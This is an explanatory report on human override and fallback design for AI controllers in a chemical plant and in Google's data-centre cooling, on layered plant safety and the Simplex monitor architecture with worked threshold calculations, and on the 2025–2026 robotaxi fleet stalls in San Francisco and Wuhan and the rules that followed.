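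Operators also need to know that they are allowed to stop the model. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study based on interviews at the plant, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had the means to override it but were evidently unsure of their authority. If a hazard had been developing quickly, the phone call alone could have made the override too late.

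### What the companies reported

Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the plant, reported that the test produced no off-specification product and needed essentially no human intervention. JSR sold the business in April 2022, and it became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the new owner had formally adopted the system after almost a year of operation, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. The reported 40% saving applies only to the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant. Sakura said in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

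These figures all come from companies that built, sold or bought the system, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The steam figure compares the AI with earlier manual operation, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the difference. The four years of routine use are stronger evidence, because a plant that repeatedly had to take back control of the valves would probably have stopped using the system.

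The accounts conflict over whether the model changed. Yokogawa claimed in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and Chai's slides list zero model changes. But the case study describes a new version, with higher stability, that started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If the same model kept working on altered equipment, that would be some evidence of robustness. A new version is a new controller, so the 840 hours its predecessor ran are only indirect evidence about it. Careful operators would return to advisory-only mode with every new version before letting it control the plant.

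When the case study was written, staff were building another version of the controller to hold the level within 2% of its target instead of 5%. They planned to go back to the current version if the new one didn't work well enough. Keeping an old version ready protects against a bad update but not against a broken sensor, which would give wrong readings to both versions.

### Cooling Google's data centres

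Google also began, in 2016, with a model that only recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. This cut those cooling systems' energy use by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But staff found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether the savings were possible without that work.

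*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system built by Google and its AI company DeepMind. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use, and the software picks the combination that needs the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sends the chosen actions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out on equipment such as fans and water chillers.

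The two checks run on different computers, so a fault in the cloud software does not disable the local check. The software also estimates a confidence level for each action and discards actions with low confidence. The developers restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence over the model's. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system switches automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state, and the cooling then runs on the rules already installed at the site. This gives Google a better fallback than the Yokkaichi plant had for its two valves. The switch is gradual, which control engineers call *bumpless transfer*. The new controller starts from the current positions of the valves and fans and adjusts them from there, because a sudden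 jump to its own settings could disturb the cooling during the handover.

Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state or say how long a data centre can stay in it. The automatic switch happens after a constraint is violated, so the constraints must be set some margin short of the temperatures that damage servers. The published account gives no figures for that margin.

The improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, but their graph shows an average over the preceding twelve months, so some of the rise may reflect early months dropping out of the average. These are Google's own measurements and are not directly comparable with the 40% for the earlier system. A count of how often operators took over or the automatic switch operated would have been more informative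 about the override than any energy figure. The account describes the system as it was in 2018, and Google may have changed it since.

### Wider use by 2026

Yokogawa's algorithm has since spread to larger installations. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that several learned controllers now run parts of a unit in Saudi Arabia that removes acidic gases from natural gas. The engineers introduced them one subsection at a time and left the plant's interlocks intact. In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. Because each controller may have adapted to the behaviour of those around it, the emergency plan has to state whether an operator who stops one must also stop the others.

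Learned control is also becoming a standard part of industrial control systems. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announces a version of the CENTUM control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. An earlier version of CENTUM runs the conventional automation at Yokkaichi. A buyer should ask whether the conventional automation keeps working when the AI functions crash, because a model and its fallback can fail together if they run on the same computer.

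Data-centre equipment has become harder to protect. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), air cooling alone can no longer cope once a rack draws more than about 20–30 kW, which is now common in AI clusters, and their load fluctuates rapidly because thousands of processors work in step. A controller that sends new instructions every five minutes, as Google's did in 2018, would be too slow to handle those fluctuations alone. Fast conventional control loops have to respond between instructions and keep running when someone switches the model off.

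### The layers beneath the AI

A chemical plant has several layers of protection, each meant to work when the one above it has failed. None of the layers in the table needs a learned model.

| Layer | What sets it off | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | A reading moves away from its target | A valve or pump adjusts | A sensor, the control computer and power |
| Operator alarm | A reading passes an alarm limit | A person investigates and acts | A working alarm, a trained person and enough time |
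| Safety instrumented system | Its own sensor reaches a trip point | Valves close or heating stops until someone resets it | Its own sensors, logic solver and valves |
| Relief device | Pressure reaches a set value | A spring-loaded valve opens or a disc bursts | A clear path for the released material |

The *safety instrumented system* is the automatic protection covered by the IEC standard. It compares a few physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure, with fixed limits, and does not take efficiency or product quality into account. Designers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when the plant needs it. At safety integrity level 2, for example, this chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

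These numbers are only useful if the trip fails independently of whatever caused the problem. Suppose the AI layer and the feedback loops beneath it let a column overheat once in ten years, and the trip fails once in 100 demands. The column then overheats without a trip about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the trip and the AI layer share one temperature sensor, and once in 50 years this sensor sticks at a low reading. The model adds heat because the column appears too cold, and the trip does nothing because it gets the same low reading. The column now overheats without a trip about once in 50 years, twenty times as often, even though the trip's logic and valves are as reliable as before.

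A shared power supply or computer has the same effect. So does letting the AI layer change a trip point or bypass a trip, even if the hardware is entirely separate. The model may read data from the safety system but should have no way to write to it. If a learned model decides which alarms the operator sees, the human layer also depends on the AI layer, and both can miss the same event.

The IEC allows designers to assume that an ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, unless the system itself meets the safety standard. Adding a learned model to such a system does not justify claiming more, however well the model has performed so far. Thirty-five days or even four years without an incident is little evidence about an event that should occur less than once in a century.

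### Triton, an attack on the safety system

The safety system can itself be a target. In 2017, in an attack that did not involve AI, malicious software later named Triton was installed on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers had gone through the company's networks to reach an engineering workstation that could reprogram the controllers. In August, some of the controllers detected an inconsistency in their own operation and shut the plant down safely, and a later investigation found the software. Investigators concluded that the attackers, who wanted to control the safety system unnoticed, had probably caused the shutdown by mistake.

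According to Julian Gutmanis, who took part in the response, the plant had already tripped once in June. Staff put this down to an equipment fault and restarted with the attackers still in the network. Triton shows the value of the rule in the earlier heating plant example, where the plant could leave its fuel trip only after someone had found the cause. An unexplained trip may be a sign that someone has tampered with the safety system, and staff who reset it without finding the cause may then be relying on a compromised device.

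The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but the switch was set to allow it. The direct lessons are to keep the key in the blocking position, separate the safety network from all others and regularly compare the running program with an approved copy. A learned controller increases the risk because it usually needs more connections than the automation it replaces, sometimes including a link to the cloud. Someone who gains control of the model can send harmful settings to the plant. An independent trip will contain the damage unless the same password, workstation or network route also gives access to the trip. A spring-loaded relief valve has no program to alter, so it is worth keeping even when the electronics seem reliable.

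### Switching while the plant can still recover

A trip prevents the accident but stops production, and restarting a distillation column can take a long time. It's better to replace the learned controller before the process reaches the trip point. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture* for this in the 1990s. *Run-time assurance*, a term common in aviation, covers Simplex and other designs that keep a system safe by checking it while it runs instead of proving beforehand that it always behaves well.

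Simplex has three parts. An untrusted controller, here the learned model, normally runs the plant. A trusted controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse and test thoroughly, though it may waste energy. A monitor decides which of the two is in charge. Engineers design and run the system in five steps:

1. They set the limit that the plant must not cross.
2. They work out the *recoverable region*, which contains every condition from which the trusted controller can keep the plant within that limit.
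3. They calculate how far the plant could move, under the worst command the model could give, before the trusted controller takes effect.
4. They allow the model to act only where even this worst movement would leave the plant inside the recoverable region.
5. The monitor checks the plant's condition at short intervals and hands control to the trusted controller as soon as the plant leaves the permitted area.

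If R is the recoverable region and τ is the delay before the trusted controller takes effect, the model may control the plant only while every condition the plant could reach within τ lies in R. Engineers don't have to predict what the model will do, because the calculation already covers the worst possible command. This makes the design attractive for neural networks, which engineers can rarely analyse completely. The guarantee depends instead on the trusted controller, the monitor, the sensors and the assumptions about how fast the plant can move.

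Google's system has many of the same elements, including local checks, continuous monitoring and working rules to fall back on. At Yokkaichi, according to the published accounts, the operators decide whether to stop the AI, and the interlocks act if they don't. An automatic fallback for the two valves may still be feasible. Conventional automation failed to keep the level steady while saving steam, but a trusted fallback controller would only have to keep the column safe, so it could use as much steam as it needed and reduce the flow into the column.

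### Calculating the switching threshold

In an invented column, the safety system trips at 180 °C and the normal temperature is 155 °C. Under the worst command from the model, the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. The monitor and the valves need 2 minutes to put the trusted controller in effective control. The temperature then rises by another 8 °C, because hot metal and liquid keep releasing heat after the steam valve has closed. The monitor therefore has to switch at:

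**trip point − further rise − (worst-case rate × delay) = 180 − 8 − (2 × 2) = 168 °C**

If the monitor switches at 168 °C, the column reaches 172 °C before the trusted controller takes effect, then peaks at 180 °C, exactly the trip point. A sensor that reads 1 °C too low would therefore cause a trip. A real design would subtract a margin for such errors and switch at perhaps 166 °C. The examples below use 168 °C to keep the arithmetic simple.

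The return to the model needs hysteresis, so the exit threshold is below 168 °C and has a *dwell time*, the uninterrupted period for which the exit condition must hold. Suppose the temperature must stay below 160 °C for 30 minutes. After a return at just under 160 °C, even the worst command takes 4 minutes to bring the column back to 168 °C, so the two controllers can't alternate more than about once every 34 minutes.

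A cool column shows that the trusted controller works, but the model may still be faulty. During the 30 minutes, the model can run in shadow mode so that engineers can see whether it would still add heat. After a second switch in one day, the column could stay under the trusted controller until an engineer finds the cause.

### If the assumed rate is wrong

The threshold depends on the rate of 2 °C a minute, which might come from a simulator or from past disturbances. Either source may omit the worst case. A model may set the valves in a combination that no operator ever tried, and in a reactor whose reaction produces heat, heating speeds up as the temperature rises.

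The table shows the peak temperature if the monitor switches at 168 °C but the temperature is rising at a different rate than assumed. The further rise after takeover might stay at 8 °C, or it might grow in proportion to the rate because a faster rise leaves more heat in the column.

| Real rate | Peak, further rise stays at 8 °C | Threshold needed | Peak, further rise grows with the rate | Threshold needed |
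|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C/min | 178 °C | 170 °C | 174 °C | 174 °C |
| 2 °C/min | 180 °C | 168 °C | 180 °C | 168 °C |
| 3 °C/min | 182 °C | 166 °C | 186 °C | 162 °C |
| 4 °C/min | 184 °C | 164 °C | 192 °C | 156 °C |

The peaks above 180 °C are the temperatures the column would reach without a trip. At 3 °C a minute, the monitor switches and the trusted controller responds as designed, but the column still passes 180 °C and the safety system shuts it down. The plant loses production but nobody gets hurt, provided that the trip is independent. If the trip reads the same faulty sensor or runs on the same computer as the model, only the relief device is left to protect the column.

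Lowering the threshold helps only until it nears the normal temperature. If the temperature rises at 4 °C a minute and the further rise increases in proportion, the monitor would have to switch at 156 °C, 1 °C above normal, and the model would rarely be in control. Shortening the delay is often better. At 3 °C a minute with a further rise of 12 °C, cutting the delay from 2 minutes to 1 lets the monitor switch at 165 °C instead of 162 °C.

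The monitor can also check the assumption that the temperature rises no faster than 2 °C a minute. If it measures a faster rise, the calculation no longer applies, and control should pass to the trusted controller at once, whatever the temperature. If this handover is triggered at 160 °C with the temperature rising at 3 °C a minute, even the proportional case peaks at 178 °C. Waiting until 168 °C would cause a trip. The monitor needs time to distinguish a real rise from a few seconds of sensor noise, and this time should be counted in the 2 minutes of delay.

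### Missing and stale readings

The monitor needs a current temperature reading to compare with 168 °C. A missing or outdated critical reading should therefore be an entry criterion in its own right. The timestamp has to come from the sensor or the device next to it, because a computer further along may put a new time on an old value. A reading with a fresh timestamp can still be wrong. Real temperature readings usually vary in the last digit, so a value that has not changed at all for several minutes suggests a stuck sensor, like the tank gauge that stayed at 60% in the heating plant.

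Designers have three basic responses to a missing reading:

| Response | What happens | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Another sensor or a calculated value replaces the reading | The replacement does not share the fault |
| Bound conservatively | The monitor assumes the worst value possible since the last good reading | Engineers know how fast the quantity can change |
| Hold | Valves and pumps keep their last positions for a limited time | The process stays safe for that time without correction |

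Substituting another reading disturbs the plant least. A second thermometer on a separate cable is a good replacement. A learned model's estimate from other readings may be acceptable for a few minutes of efficient operation. The monitor should not rely on that estimate, however, because it is most likely to be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions that cause the learned controller to make mistakes.

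For a conservative bound, the monitor adds 2 °C for every minute since the last good reading. If that reading was 160 °C, the column could have reached 168 °C after 4 minutes, and the monitor has to switch by then. After a last reading of 166 °C, it has only 1 minute:

**longest permitted age = (168 − last good reading) ÷ 2 minutes**

A fixed time limit is less safe. With a limit of 5 minutes and a last reading of 166 °C, the column could reach 176 °C before the monitor switches, and the trip would follow. The 2 minutes of delay already cover the normal age of a reading, so the formula needs to include only the additional time.

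Holding the last position suits a brief gap in communication, perhaps 30 seconds, in a process that changes slowly. In the heating plant, it would have caused the oil spill. A hold therefore needs a time limit and a defined next step.

A command can also be out of date when it arrives, because conditions may have changed since the readings used to calculate it. Each command should therefore carry an expiry time, after which the local control system rejects it. Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the cloud and the data centre as one of eight safeguards, and a local system that is due to receive a message every five minutes can detect when one is missing. Cruzes recommends testing actions on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the installation, before carrying them out. If the twin is running on readings that are ten minutes old, an action may pass the test even though it has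 since become dangerous.

Switching to the trusted controller doesn't help if it needs the same missing sensor reading. The column then needs a mode that works without that reading, such as holding the steam valve at a fixed low position and reducing the flow into the column. The operator can maintain this mode while someone repairs the sensor. When the reading returns, it should stay valid for a set period before the model controls the valves again.

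## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in the road

In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, large numbers of driverless cars stopped in traffic, and nobody could move them quickly. A robotaxi company may have to look after more than a thousand cars at once, spread across a city and sharing its roads with ambulances. Both incidents involved AI systems, because the cars use learned models to perceive the road and drive. The harm came from where the cars stopped and how long they stayed there. The published accounts do not show that a model made a dangerous driving decision in either city.

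### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that can't finish its trip is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't cover where the car stops, how long it may stay there or what happens to the traffic behind it. A car stopped in the middle lane of a bridge therefore meets the definition, as does one parked at the kerb.

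The companion rules for commercial service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, go a little further. A company applying for a permit must describe how its cars can stop safely after a failure. The description must cover moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable" and driving on until the car reaches a place where it can stop.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that the concept of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for what counts as low enough risk. Smith connects this to the levels of automation defined by the engineering association SAE. At level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in a moving lane, where a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3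 is arguably the right label. That label would be a problem for Waymo, because its cars have nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

When a single car stops in a lane, other drivers go around it, a remote employee looks through its cameras, and a crew fetches it if necessary. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each gets stuck for about nine hours a year, independently of the others. On average one car is stuck at any moment, and more than five are stuck together for only a few hours a year, so five retrieval crews are plenty. Now suppose one shared fault stops all 1,000 cars for the same nine hours. The yearly average is still one stuck car, but if a crew needs half an hour per car, the five crews will reach only 90 cars before the fault ends, even if traffic doesn't delay them.

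Faults that strike many cars for the same reason are *correlated*. A safety record built up from single stops says little about them.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a large driverless fleet in San Francisco when much of the city lost power. The two main accounts are Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* describes how the city finally reached the company. These sources give no clock times, so the order of some events in the table is approximate.

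| Event | Account |
|---|---|
| A fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cuts power to about 30% of the city | SFCTA |
| Traffic lights fail on major roads; police direct traffic by hand; the emergency department advises residents to stay at home | Waymo |
| Waymo's cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, but some ask remote staff for confirmation, and the requests pile up | Waymo |
| Over 1,500 cars stall at dark junctions or in traffic lanes | SFCTA |
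| City officials try to contact Waymo and succeed only after the mayor calls personally | CBS News |
| At least three cars obstruct emergency services; one ambulance loses 40 minutes | SFCTA |
| Waymo pauses the service, tells its cars to pull over and park, and returns them to depots in waves | Waymo |
| People retrieve at least 63 cars manually; first responders deal with at least two of these | SFCTA |

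The robotaxis stalled by the blackout also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo called the suspension temporary but did not say in its post when the service resumed or what conditions had to be met first. Possible criteria for resuming include restored power, an empty request queue, and a working line to the city's emergency department. Power can return well before the other two are met.

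### The company's account and the city's

Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time many requests came at once, and some cars waited too long for an answer. The company attributed the congestion mainly to the scale of the outage but said its cars' delays had contributed.

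The figures of 7,000 crossings and 1,500 stalled cars are compatible, because a car can cross four junctions smoothly and then block the fifth for half an hour. The number of successful crossings is the less useful measure here, because ambulance crews are affected by how many lanes are blocked and for how long. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what the ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when the company would have more capacity.

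By these counts, about one stalled car in 24 needed someone to retrieve it in person. The rest presumably resumed driving on their own or after a remote response, which suggests that most of the cars were physically able to drive and were waiting for permission.

City officials were just as concerned about communication. According to SFCTA, Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in assistance requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Firefighters use that hotline to get a car moved, so the overload that made the hotline necessary also slowed it down. A chemical plant's emergency shutdown system has the same weakness if it shares a sensor with the controller it is meant to stop.

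Waymo apologised. One of its managers, quoted by CBS News, took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" of that evening. Both sides agreed that the company had relied too much on first responders to remove its cars, although Waymo also pointed out that it had trained more than 25,000 of them in handling its vehicles. It has since made or promised several changes:

- software that tells the cars about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions with fewer requests
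- more training for the staff who answer the emergency hotline
- a triage system that ranks problems by urgency
- revised emergency protocols, worked out with the mayor's team.

Within days of the outage, Smith offered three explanations and labelled them as speculation. The power cut might have taken down the wireless networks, leaving the cars without remote help. Remote staff might have been able to reach the cars but had no suggestion that the cars' software would accept. Or the company might have managed its queue of help requests badly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's post supports an overloaded queue as at least part of the cause and does not address the other two explanations.

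Californian rules distinguish a *remote driver*, who steers and brakes in real time, from a *remote assistant*, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal. An assistant's advice is not an override in the strict sense, because the AI layer still makes the decision and might reject every suggestion. If a fleet has only remote assistants, someone has to go to the car to move it against the software's decision.

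### A queue with one person per car

Waymo has not published its staffing, so these numbers are invented. If 1,500 cars each send one help request every 10 minutes, 150 requests arrive each minute. Forty staff who need 30 seconds per request can answer 80 a minute, so the backlog grows by 70 a minute.

It doesn't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. The queue settles when the cars still moving ask only as often as the staff can answer:

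**cars waiting = fleet − (answers per minute × minutes between requests) = 1,500 − (80 × 10) = 700**

The queue passes 400 within 10 minutes and 650 within half an hour. After that, almost half the fleet is stopped at any moment, and a car waits on average 700 ÷ 80 minutes, or 8 minutes 45 seconds, each time it sends a request. A passenger's car drives for 10 minutes and then stops for nearly as long, possibly in the middle of a junction.

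| Invented case | Requests per minute if nobody waits | Answers possible per minute | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: each car asks once in 2 hours | 12.5 | 80 | About 6 | 30 s |
| Blackout: each car asks once in 10 minutes | 150 | 80 | 700 | 8 min 45 s |
| Blackout, and each answer takes 60 s | 150 | 40 | 1,100 | 27 min 30 s |
| Blackout with 80 staff | 150 | 160 | About 70 | Just over 30 s |
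| Blackout, but each car asks once in 20 minutes | 75 | 80 | About 40 | Just over 30 s |

The 40 staff fail completely in the blackout, but a manager could not predict this from the daily statistics. Only about six of them are busy at a time on an ordinary day, so a manager looking at that figure would conclude that the team is far too large.

The third case is probably closer to a real emergency than the second, because a junction full of stopped cars, police officers and pedestrians takes longer to assess than a normal one. Doubling the time per answer more than triples the wait. The model leaves out cars that block each other. Smith noticed this in pictures from San Francisco and pointed out that staff may have to free particular cars first. In a row of ten stopped robotaxis, an answer to the fifth car is useless until the four in front have moved. A system that treats each car as a separate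 case can use much of its capacity on cars that are still blocked.

Waymo's new software reduces the number of requests. As the last row shows, halving them helps about as much as hiring another 40 people, and it takes effect at once. However, cars now cross some dark junctions without the human check that Waymo once thought prudent. Whether this is less safe depends on how often remote staff used to reject what the car proposed, and Waymo doesn't give that figure in its post. Triage gets help sooner to the few cars that block an ambulance, provided someone knows which ones they are, but it makes all the others wait longer.

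More staff, fewer requests and better triage all raise the number of simultaneous faults a fleet can handle, but they don't remove the limit. A fallback that needs one person per vehicle can handle scattered faults but fails when a shared cause affects many cars at once. A fallback scales if each car can carry it out alone, either after a single command to the fleet or after detecting that no help is coming. Waymo's instruction to pull over and park was such a command, but it came after the streets had filled up.

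An earlier entry criterion would have to be measurable, like those that put a power grid into its alert state. For the invented fleet, it might be an average wait of more than two minutes, or more than 20 dark signals within a square kilometre. The cars would then accept no new passengers, finish or shorten their current trips, and park wherever they could without sending a request. With the numbers above, it takes less than three minutes for the average wait to exceed two minutes, and at that point about 160 cars are standing still instead of 700. This mode would need kerb space for 1,500 cars, which a dense city may not have, so the plan should include car parks and depots and the order in which to fill them.

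Specialists had described this kind of failure before the San Francisco outage. Smith recalls that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in transport. He and Matt Wansley had also called for plans that account for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has its largest fleet in Wuhan, where its cars stalled without a blackout. People began calling at 20:57 to say that Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move, according to the police notice in HK01's Hong Kong news report *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. A traffic officer cited in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, put the number at 100 or more.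 Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000. If both figures are right, roughly a tenth of the fleet stopped, and it is unclear what the other cars were doing.

The police reported no injuries and said passengers had got out safely. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. One man, identified by HK01 only as Mr Lu, was on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. The emergency button didn't connect, and calls from the screen in the back seat cut off. At about 22:00, after what he described as nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the hard shoulder. He was still afraid to get out, and stayed inside until police and an Apollo Go employee arrived at about 23:00.

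His timing doesn't quite fit the police notice, because a two-hour wait ending at 22:00 would have begun almost an hour before the first call to the police. Either the failure started earlier than the official account suggests or he overestimated the wait. More importantly, the car eventually moved to the shoulder without a driver, so at least in this case, nothing mechanical had been keeping it in the lane.

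FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the later restart, describes another passenger who fared better. He recalls a message on the screen that told him to stay in the car with his seat belt on and said staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, heard that the network had failed, and walked away. The two accounts suggest that the support line worked for some callers and not for others, as one would expect when passengers in a hundred cars call at the same time.

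The message to stay in the car may also have been good advice only on some roads. A passenger on a quiet street is safer on the pavement, but one on an elevated road is probably safer inside the car with the hazard lights on than walking between lanes. The advice has to depend on the car's location, which its systems can usually determine.

### Official findings and press claims about the cause

By early September 2026, the only official explanation made public was still the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". FintecDaily reported that Wuhan's transport bureau had said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation, and that Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, also found no public explanation from the government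 or the company.

The press has offered two explanations. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a large Chinese news portal, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a strategy of stopping on the spot. It names no source, though the claim fits what support staff told passengers about a network fault. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report, attributes a different account to Nikkei Asia and Reuters, in which preliminary findings blame Baidu engineers who wanted to collect data and, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop where they were. Both outlets mention rear-end collisions, but the police notice does not.

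Until someone publishes a finding on what stopped the cars, a careful operator should prepare for both explanations. If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, they need a way to leave the road without the cloud. If an engineer's command stopped them, the fleet-wide command needs safeguards. An emergency stop for every car in a city is useful, but sending it by mistake creates an emergency. The command could require approval from two people, go to a few cars before the rest, and make cars park instead of stopping in their lane.

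### The permit freeze and the restart

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended all rides in Wuhan. Later that month, three national agencies, including the industry ministry, met with officials from cities that have robotaxis, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, also a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The agencies asked local governments to review their own schemes and tighten monitoring, and China stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles.

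The freeze limited how much worse a similar failure could become by preventing companies from adding cars to a fleet, starting a new trial or moving into another city. Cars that already had permits stayed on the road while officials checked whether they shared the fault. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were running normally. Only Wuhan lost its service. Taxis, buses and the metro could presumably absorb the passengers there, so the suspension was easy to bear, but it might be harder in a city that depended on driverless cars.

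Bloomberg reported in July, again citing unnamed sources, that the industry-wide review had ended in late June and that some cities had then gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents had seen Apollo Go cars on the road since early July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that passengers could order rides in the Hanyang and Caidian districts and the economic development zone. A month later, FintecDaily found that users in the development zone completed trips, while those in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

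The restart sequence looks sensible, with safety drivers first and outer districts before the crowded centre. But neither Baidu nor the authorities have published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the fleet came back because it met a technical test, such as parking safely with its connection cut off, or because four months had passed. A city planning its own exit criteria therefore can't learn much from the Wuhan case.

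A new national standard may make such a test compulsory. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry released it in August and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires a means of overriding and deactivating the system, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The version submitted for approval in June, as described by 凤凰网, also required the car to respond reasonably using its own on-board system when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. This requirement addresses both the overloaded queue in San Francisco and a lost connection in Wuhan. A deactivation switch alone would do little in either case, because a deactivated car would still block the road.

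### California's emergency orders

California's response gives powers to the people at the scene. A state law from 2024 on how driverless cars must deal with emergency services, reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026. The DMV adopted the detailed rules on 28 April 2026. The main powers are these:

| Means | Who may use it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated phone line | Emergency response officials | Answer within 30 seconds at any hour when its cars are on the road |
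| Voice link in the car | Officials near the car | Connect them to remote staff within 30 seconds |
| Emergency geofencing message | Emergency response officials | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
| Manual override in the car, if it has one | Law enforcement and firefighters | Provide access and training |

"Emergency response officials" include police officers, firefighters, medical crews and dispatchers, so a dispatcher can clear a street of robotaxis without asking the mayor or the DMV. The event must be an emergency, defined as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The message can identify the area by an address, a junction or coordinates, and can be sent by any commonly available means of communication.

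The remote staff who answer the phone line and the voice link must understand the car's situation and be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These powers let staff override the car, whereas the assistance in December 2025 may have been only advice. The 30-second limit also addresses the overloaded hotline, since a company can hardly meet it during a surge unless it keeps some staff off the ordinary queue.

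The 30-second rule doesn't cover the ordinary queue, so a car that asks for confirmation at a dark junction may still wait 10 minutes for an answer if no official calls about it. Companies must tell the DMV how they would handle a lost connection and what happens after a car reaches a minimal risk condition, and they must use a redundant communications network. A description in a permit application is weaker than a maximum waiting time, but the DMV can hold the company to it.

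### Two minutes to give the order

According to the California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. The regulation itself gives the company two minutes to issue a direction to its fleet, but sets no deadline for emptying the zone.

The rule's time limit covers only the step between the official's decision and the command. It doesn't cover the time the official takes to notice the problem or the time the cars take to drive out through traffic. On 20 December 2025, a company could have sent the direction in ten seconds and its cars could still have been stuck, because a car that won't cross a dark junction without help can't leave a zone surrounded by them. The duty works well for a burning building on an otherwise normal day, but in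 a blackout across a third of the city it depends on cars that can get out by themselves.

The regulation requires access to a manual override inside the car only if the car has one, although the press release lists such access among the new requirements. The regulation names law enforcement and firefighters but not ambulance crews, who lost 40 minutes in San Francisco. Paramedics can still have remote staff release the car by using the phone line or the voice link.

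An order ends after a duration that the official sets based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency and may extend. An earlier version, shown as deleted text in a draft from California DMV (2026), would have kept cars out until the agency that issued the message allowed them back. In its official explanation of the change, California DMV cites comments that the earlier version went beyond the law passed in 2024.

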